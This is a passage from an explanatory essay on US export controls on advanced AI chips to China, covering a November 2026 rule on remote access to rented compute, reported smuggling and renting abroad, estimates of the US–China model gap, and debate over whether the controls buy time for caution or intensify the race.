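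Controls on shipments also didn't stop a Chinese company from renting time on chips in Malaysia or Thailand and using them over the internet. The bureau closed much of this gap with a rule it announced on 16 November 2026. A seller now needs a licence to supply a data centre in any country if the data centre will give Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence.

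The Vanguard USA gives this threshold as about 750 H100s, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both are right, because one of the newer Blackwell chips has a TPP of roughly 36,000. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to do 10²⁵ calculations, the European AI Act's threshold, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. A Chinese developer that rents just under the limit is therefore unlikely to train a frontier model there. But the limit applies to a single data centre or several linked ones, so a company might run its experiments on chips rented in smaller numbers from many unconnected data centres.

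The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies based in the United States. Data centres must check who owns their customers. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that foreigners who help others evade the rule can lose access to American technology, and countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their exports to the United States.

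| When | What the United States did | What Chinese developers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted the best AI chips and chip-making machines | Buy versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Judged chips by processing power and followed Chinese companies abroad | Buy weaker chips, rent better ones abroad or smuggle them |
| December 2024 | Restricted the fast memory that AI chips need | Use stocks they had already bought |
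| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licences | Carry on as before, since nobody enforced the plan |
| January 2026 | Allowed case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Buy these chips legally, with a licence |
| November 2026 | Restricted renting abroad and sales to five more countries | Rent smaller amounts, or smuggle |

The controls meet the four requirements in an unusual way. The countries they restrict never agreed to them. They cover foreign companies but not the American ones that build most frontier models. Verification depends on sellers and data centres checking their customers, but the penalties are severe, because a company that loses access to American chips may go out of business.

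### How well they work

In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China the year before, with 140,000 as its middle figure. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports a case in which American prosecutors say people used hairdryers to move the serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that inspectors would think the real ones hadn't left.

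Officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Tech Portal reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, while CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts its deals at $12 billion. Megaspeed denies sending chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The new rule followed four days later.

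Renting chips may have mattered as much as smuggling them. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, says that the Chinese developer Moonshot trained its model Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, a claim he attributes to the White House. He also cites a former OpenAI researcher's finding that nearly every frontier Chinese model used chips that the controls should have kept from its developer.

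Fedasiuk supports the controls and was describing somebody else's research. He also points out that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI developer has its headquarters there. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nvidia has said that many customers have their bills sent to Singapore but almost all of those products are shipped elsewhere.

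This evidence shows that the controls leak, but companies wouldn't go to so much trouble if they could get enough chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

Even so, Chinese developers are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese and open-weight models trailed the best American ones by about four months in 2026. Amodei said the lead was usually no more than six to twelve months. Estimates vary partly because researchers compare models by test scores, which developers can train for, and partly because companies keep their newest models private for different lengths of time. Amodei also has an interest in how large people think the lead is, since he supports keeping it.

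A gap of four months is smaller than the shortage of chips would suggest. If the computing power in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, a rival using the same methods with a quarter of the computing power would be a year behind, and one with about 63 per cent would be four months behind. Chinese companies as a group have much less than that, since five American companies owned about 70 per cent of the world's total. They must be making up the difference in other ways, perhaps by using foreign chips or better methods, or by training their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called *distillation*.

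Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Open-weight models also limit what controls can achieve, because governments cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

### Buying time or speeding up the race

All the other means of restraint rely on developers to limit themselves, whereas export controls limit their foreign competitors. Under the chip rules, OpenAI and Google can train models as large as they like, and they may even get more chips because Chinese companies get fewer.

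Supporters reply that a country can be careful only if it is ahead. If Chinese developers were four months behind, American companies could jointly make nearly three six-week delays like Anthropic's before losing their lead. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer risks the further ahead it is. An American pause might also shrink the lead by less than the arithmetic suggests, because rivals that learn from American models would have fewer new ones to learn from.

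This argument depends on the leaders using the time to be careful. The chip rules don't require them to, and the president has said that he won't let anyone hold them back. The controls may put OpenAI further ahead of DeepSeek, but not further ahead of Google or Anthropic, which can buy the same chips. An American company that hurries because of its American rivals therefore has as much reason to hurry as before.

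Opponents think the controls make the race worse. A government that expects to lose access to foreign chips has a strong reason to build its own industry, as China is doing, and once it succeeds, the United States can no longer restrain it by withholding chips. The experiment on unsafe choices described earlier also suggests that players who are behind take more risks. The controls also create mistrust, because a country that believes a rival wants to keep it weak will suspect that a treaty on AI has the same purpose. China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion" and said China would take measures to protect its interests, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

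The events of November only partly support this last argument. Trump and Xi met three days after the bureau announced the rule, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes hand-holding and a brief hug. The two governments can evidently quarrel over chips and still talk about AI. But they have only talked, and an agreement to admit each other's inspectors would require much more trust.

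The same controls could support restraint if countries could have them lifted by limiting their own research. At present, the rules apply to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, so a company that stopped all its dangerous research and invited inspectors in would still need a licence. For the five countries in the November rule, the bureau will consider how well each enforces export controls, which gives Malaysia a reason to catch smugglers but no reason to make sure that models are trained safely. Under an arrangement like the Montreal Protocol, the United States and its allies would sell chips to countries that accepted a limit on training and let inspectors check it. American developers would have to accept the limit too, because it is otherwise hard to see why China should.

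Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports Trump's remark that Nvidia might sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would keep China a fixed distance behind the United States while AI research sped up in both countries.

### When researchers moved first, and when governments did

Scientists started several of the limits that governments later enforced. Biologists halted their recombinant DNA experiments two years before the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines. Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol. By the time officials acted, experts had argued for years over where to set the limits, and many of the people bound by them already thought them reasonable. AI companies' safety policies also came before the European and Californian laws on such policies.

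Efforts to control nuclear weapons were less successful. In 1946 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, helped write a plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on inspections or on when the Americans would give up their bombs. Governments didn't finish writing the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, when five countries already had the bomb.

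A norm among researchers can also help enforce a treaty after governments sign it. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American bomb project in 1944, wanted citizens to have a legal right and duty to report breaches of a disarmament treaty. He called this *societal verification*. Pasechnik's defection shows how much such a person can reveal. A new AI method may leave no trace for an inspector to find, so a researcher who objects to it may be the only source of information. Governments could agree to protect such people, as California does in a limited way, but they can't make researchers object by passing a law.

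When American officials wrote the chip controls, the Chinese researchers they meant to slow had no such norm. An engineer at Moonshot who rents chips in Thailand breaks no promise and loses no colleague's respect, so the officials have to detect such rentals themselves.
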